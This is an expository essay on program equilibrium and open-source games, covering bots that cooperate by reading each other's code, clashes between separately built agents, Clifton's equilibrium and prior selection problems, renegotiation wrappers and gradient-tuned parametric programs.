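CliqueBot defects against all four of these programs, and they defect against it, apart from the ε-grounded FairBot's occasional unconditional cooperation. If θ is too high, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot also fail to cooperate with each other. At θ = 1 and ε = 0.01, PrudentBot earns 1.04 points and the ε-grounded FairBot earns 0.99, although each could have earned 3.

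The two builders must choose θ and ε without consulting each other. A PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 accepts any ε up to 0.1. The builder of the ε-grounded FairBot could also lower ε, but that requires more nested simulations. A builder who wants to be compatible with strangers should therefore make PrudentBot somewhat tolerant, even though a simplicity prior gives little information about which values of ε to expect.

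Proof-based designs can also use proof systems of different strengths. In the interview with Oesterheld, Filan pointed out that builders have to coordinate on the strength, because a program that uses too strong a system is hard for other programs to prove things about. FairBot already has this problem with WaitFairBot.

Some newer simulation-based designs need closer coordination between builders. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's programs can run several simulations at once because they all read the same public sequence of random numbers and stop at the first number below ε. If the builders choose different values of ε, the programs still stop, but their play no longer corresponds to an ordinary repeated game. Oesterheld told Filan that some of the results require builders to agree exactly on ε and the source of randomness. The programs must also punish players for using private random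 numbers, and Filan thought builders would find it hard to coordinate on this rule.

Swapping the two moves in a cooperative program can ruin its compatibility without changing its length. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any program and its transpose play opposite moves against each other, so if one builder chooses a program and another chooses its transpose, one gets 5 points and the other gets 0. It also follows that since two DupocBots cooperate with each other, two of their transposes, CupodBots, defect. Length alone therefore gives builders no reason to prefer DupocBot to CupodBot. They have to consider the payoffs to see which program makes cooperation the self-fulfilling outcome.

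These results all assume that each program can read the other's complete code. Independent builders may reveal less, for instance by letting others test a program without seeing inside it. Duclaux and colleagues represent this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. Their adaptation of DupocBot cooperates if the total probability of the programs it can prove would cooperate with it reaches a threshold. If the threshold is one half and the available information leaves DupocBot and DefectBot equally likely, the adapted program cooperates, and a real DefectBot can exploit it.

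They also prove that cooperation cannot be an equilibrium between two fixed programs if both builders can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. In their experiments, giving the programs more information about each other increased cooperation.

### Games with more than one good outcome

Fair-minded builders have one obvious outcome to aim for in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but many games have several good outcomes, and each player prefers a different one. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two people whose AI assistants each pick a time slot for a meeting, which takes place only if the slots match.

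| Slot both assistants pick | First person gets | Second person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No match | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the first person believes that the other assistant picks slot 1 if it reads the exact program "always slot 1", and otherwise picks slot 2. The first person's best choice is then to submit "always slot 1". The second person has the mirror-image belief and submits "always slot 2". The assistants pick different slots, so neither person gets anything.

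DiGiovanni and colleagues call this situation a subjective equilibrium. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, each player's program only has to be the best one given that player's beliefs, which may be wrong. The concept suits two builders with separate simplicity priors, since neither has checked their own prior against the other's choice.

The beliefs don't have to be extreme. Suppose the first person thinks the other assistant is a pushover with probability q and otherwise always picks slot 2. "Always slot 1" earns 3q on average. Any other program earns at most 1, so insisting on slot 1 is best whenever q is above one third.

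Two designs can clash even if their builders share a prior and a reference machine. Suppose the prior contains three equally likely constant programs, one for each slot, and some copiers that run the design and pick the same slot. An optimal design for the first builder matches any constant program and picks slot 1 against everything else, which earns 3 points from every copier. The second builder's best design also matches constant programs, but picks slot 2 against everything else. When the two designs meet, neither is a constant program, so one picks slot 1, the other picks slot 2, and both builders get 0.

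Other designs do just as well against this prior and treat unfamiliar programs more generously, but the more generous treatment requires an extra rule. "Otherwise, pick my favourite slot" is about the shortest way to finish the program. Builders who prefer simplicity will therefore break the tie by defaulting to their own favourite slots, which differ from builder to builder.

Fair-minded builders can have the same problem. They could use a shared coin toss to choose between slots 1 and 2, earning 2 points each on average, or settle on slot 3, which gives them only 1 point each but needs no coin. A builder whose language has built-in access to public random numbers might choose the coin toss, while the other might find slot 3 simpler. The two people would then never meet, even though both designs treat them equally.

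### The prior selection problem

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) discusses the same difficulty for AI developers who release agents to act on their behalf. Its first example is a repeated game of Chicken with unequal payoffs, in which taking turns gives one player an average of 1.75 points and the other 0.5. The players could instead get about 0.9 each, but only if one gets their way twelve times for every seven times the other does.

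Taking turns is the simpler pattern if builders describe the sequence of moves, but equal payoffs are simpler if they describe the goal. Two builders who both value fairness and simplicity could therefore choose different patterns, and each could program its agent to punish departures from its own. Clifton warns that teams who separately train agents to be fair are likely to reach incompatible equilibria, which could be disastrous when the agents meet.

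He calls this the equilibrium selection problem and adds a second, the prior selection problem. Agents often have private information, and the standard theory of such games assumes that they start with the same prior about it. Agents from different developers have no reason to share a prior unless the developers arrange it.

Clifton illustrates the danger with a threat whose target does not know whether the threatener can commit to carrying it out. Suppose the target loses 3 points by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out. It should give in if it thinks the probability that the commitment is real is above 0.3. Now suppose a committed threatener expects the target's estimate to be 0.4, but it is 0.2. The threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out. This could not have happened if both sides had used the same number, because the target would have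 given in above 0.3 and the threatener would have had no reason to make the threat below 0.3.

More observation doesn't always correct such errors. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021) gives an example based on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of some money and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The responder has been rejecting offers of less than 0.2 of the total. The main reason could be that the responder dislikes unfairness or that it wants a reputation for refusing low offers. Both explanations predict the same past behaviour, so no number of past games can distinguish them.

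The proposer now has to make an offer in a game where both players know that reputation doesn't matter. The responder will accept anything above 0.15 if their main motive is dislike of unfairness, or anything above 0.05 if it is reputation. A proposer who gives the two explanations equal weight does best with an offer just above 0.15. A proposer who is 90% sure of the reputation explanation expects slightly more from an offer just above 0.05, about 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855 compared with 0.85 from the higher offer. If the responder dislikes unfairness, the low offer fails and both get nothing.

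Reading the code could reveal the responder's real motive, which is an advantage of program games over games where players see only moves. But the builder still has to decide in advance what the program should do with that information.

Clifton's post suggests that developers could coordinate by building a single agent together or by agreeing on a full set of compatible agents. If that is too much, they could agree only on procedures for the most dangerous encounters. One such procedure would score possible beliefs by how well they fit the data both agents have seen, and the agents would adopt the belief that scores best. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs would work less well, because the target of a threat would gain by understating how credible it found the threat.

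One commenter questioned the framing and preferred to say that an agent doesn't know who its partner is, because talk of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that work only for ideal agents. The commenter also thought that developers who could coordinate completely would just deploy one agent. Another replied that developers may be able to agree on much less than their agents will face, so they need both shared priors and agents that cope when priors differ. The second view seems more useful for builders who have no contact, since they can't agree on priors but can still build agents that cope with different ones.

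Michael Dennis, another commenter, pointed out that agents can have well-defined beliefs about each other's beliefs without sharing a prior, as long as they agree on the set of possibilities. Two simplicity priors can meet this condition because every universal machine can run the same programs. The priors still weight those programs differently, so Clifton's problem remains.

One comment suggested that the people now setting norms for these encounters are in effect choosing the agents' beliefs. If enough builders design agents to follow a norm, agents will be right to expect it. A simplicity prior could be such a norm, but its value would then depend on other builders using it with the same reference machine, rather than on how common short programs are in the world.

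### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can repair a clash before it happens. Each builder starts with a default program and wraps it in a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. Check whether the counterpart is also a renegotiation program. If it is not, play the default program's move.
2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
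3. Look up a proposed improvement on that outcome, which must leave neither player worse off. If both programs propose the same improvement, play it. Otherwise, play the default.

In the scheduling example, the defaults would pick slots 1 and 2. If both wrappers pick slot 3 instead, each person gets 1 point rather than 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two wrapped DefectBots could both cooperate instead of both defecting.

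DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that builders don't weaken their bargaining position by wrapping their default program in one that is willing to renegotiate, provided they are certain that nobody will punish this willingness. No punishment means that when the programs fail to agree on an improvement, the counterpart treats the wrapped program exactly as it would have treated the default. The wrapper then changes nothing in those cases, and otherwise leaves its builder at least as well off. The two builders don't need to share a prior.

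A simplicity prior over all programs does not meet the condition, because it gives some weight to programs that punish wrappers. Even the pushover in the scheduling example violates the condition if we take its code literally, because it yields only to the exact text "always slot 1". Putting that text in a wrapper therefore loses the 3 points it would have earned. For each program that treats wrappers worse, a symmetric prior may contain an equally short one that treats them better. But wrappers that agree on an improvement are long programs with very little weight, so even a small imbalance could outweigh the benefit of renegotiating with them.

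The wrappers must also recognize each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume, as much of the literature does, that a program can check whether another follows a particular template, and they leave weaker assumptions to future work. A wrapper is therefore much like a CliqueBot that checks for a shared format instead of an exact text. Two builders can put very different defaults inside their wrappers, but both must know the format.

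It is still difficult for the programs to propose the same improvement. In an extended version, each program lists all the outcomes it would accept, and a selection rule picks an efficient outcome that appears on every list. The lists can depend on the counterpart's program. If they couldn't, and a builder added slot 3 as a fallback, the rule might choose it even when the counterpart would have accepted something better.

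DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, players always at least weakly prefer programs that guarantee them a minimum payoff, which is the lowest they receive in any efficient outcome (one where nobody can gain without someone else losing). This holds because a player can add outcomes that raise the counterpart only to the counterpart's own minimum, so the counterpart has no reason to respond by becoming more demanding. The theorem assumes that players can choose from a continuous range of outcomes, for example through shared lotteries.

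In the scheduling game, the guarantee is 1 point each, the same as slot 3. It adds nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because one efficient outcome gives the exploited player 0 and mutual defection already gives each player 1. The wrapped DefectBots can still cooperate, but only if their builders happened to choose the same improvement or included it in both lists.

Builders also need the same selection rule. No rule favours either player, since the players can reach any result under any rule by changing their lists. But builders without contact could choose different rules, and DiGiovanni and colleagues compare agreeing on a rule to agreeing on a programming language for CliqueBots.

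Repeated renegotiation also does not ensure more than the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct beliefs under which each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round. Each therefore offers only tiny improvements, so although every round makes both players better off, they end up barely above the minimum.

### Programs tuned by gradient ascent

Builders could also adjust their programs gradually, as developers do when they train neural networks. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study programs described by numbers instead of code. In their simplest model, each player i chooses a number θ_i between −5 and 5, and the program cooperates with probability

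σ(θ_i + γθ_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ_j is the other player's number, and the coupling γ sets how strongly a program responds to it. Each player repeatedly changes their own number in the direction that raises their own payoff.

Near θ = 0, both programs cooperate about half the time. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, players who start there move towards cooperation if γ is above 3/7 and towards defection if it is below. The threshold rises to 5/7 if the temptation payoff is 6 and the punishment payoff is 2.

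Cooperation may be unstable even when players move towards it. At γ = 0.7, a player facing a counterpart at the cooperative extreme can gain about 1 point by choosing a lower number, but at γ = 1.5 neither player can gain this way.

Todorov and colleagues also had the players use small neural networks to learn how strongly to respond to each other. Players who started with a coupling of 1.5 reached high joint payoffs. Those who initially ignored both players' numbers did not reliably learn to cooperate, although the same networks could represent cooperation.

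Both programs in these experiments have the same form and start with the same coupling, so the experiments don't directly test independently built designs. But the formula in the paper extends easily to programs with different couplings. Near θ = 0, each player gains by cooperating more only if the other's coupling is above 3/7. If the first program has a coupling of 1.5 and the second has none, the second player initially gains by cooperating more and the first by cooperating less.
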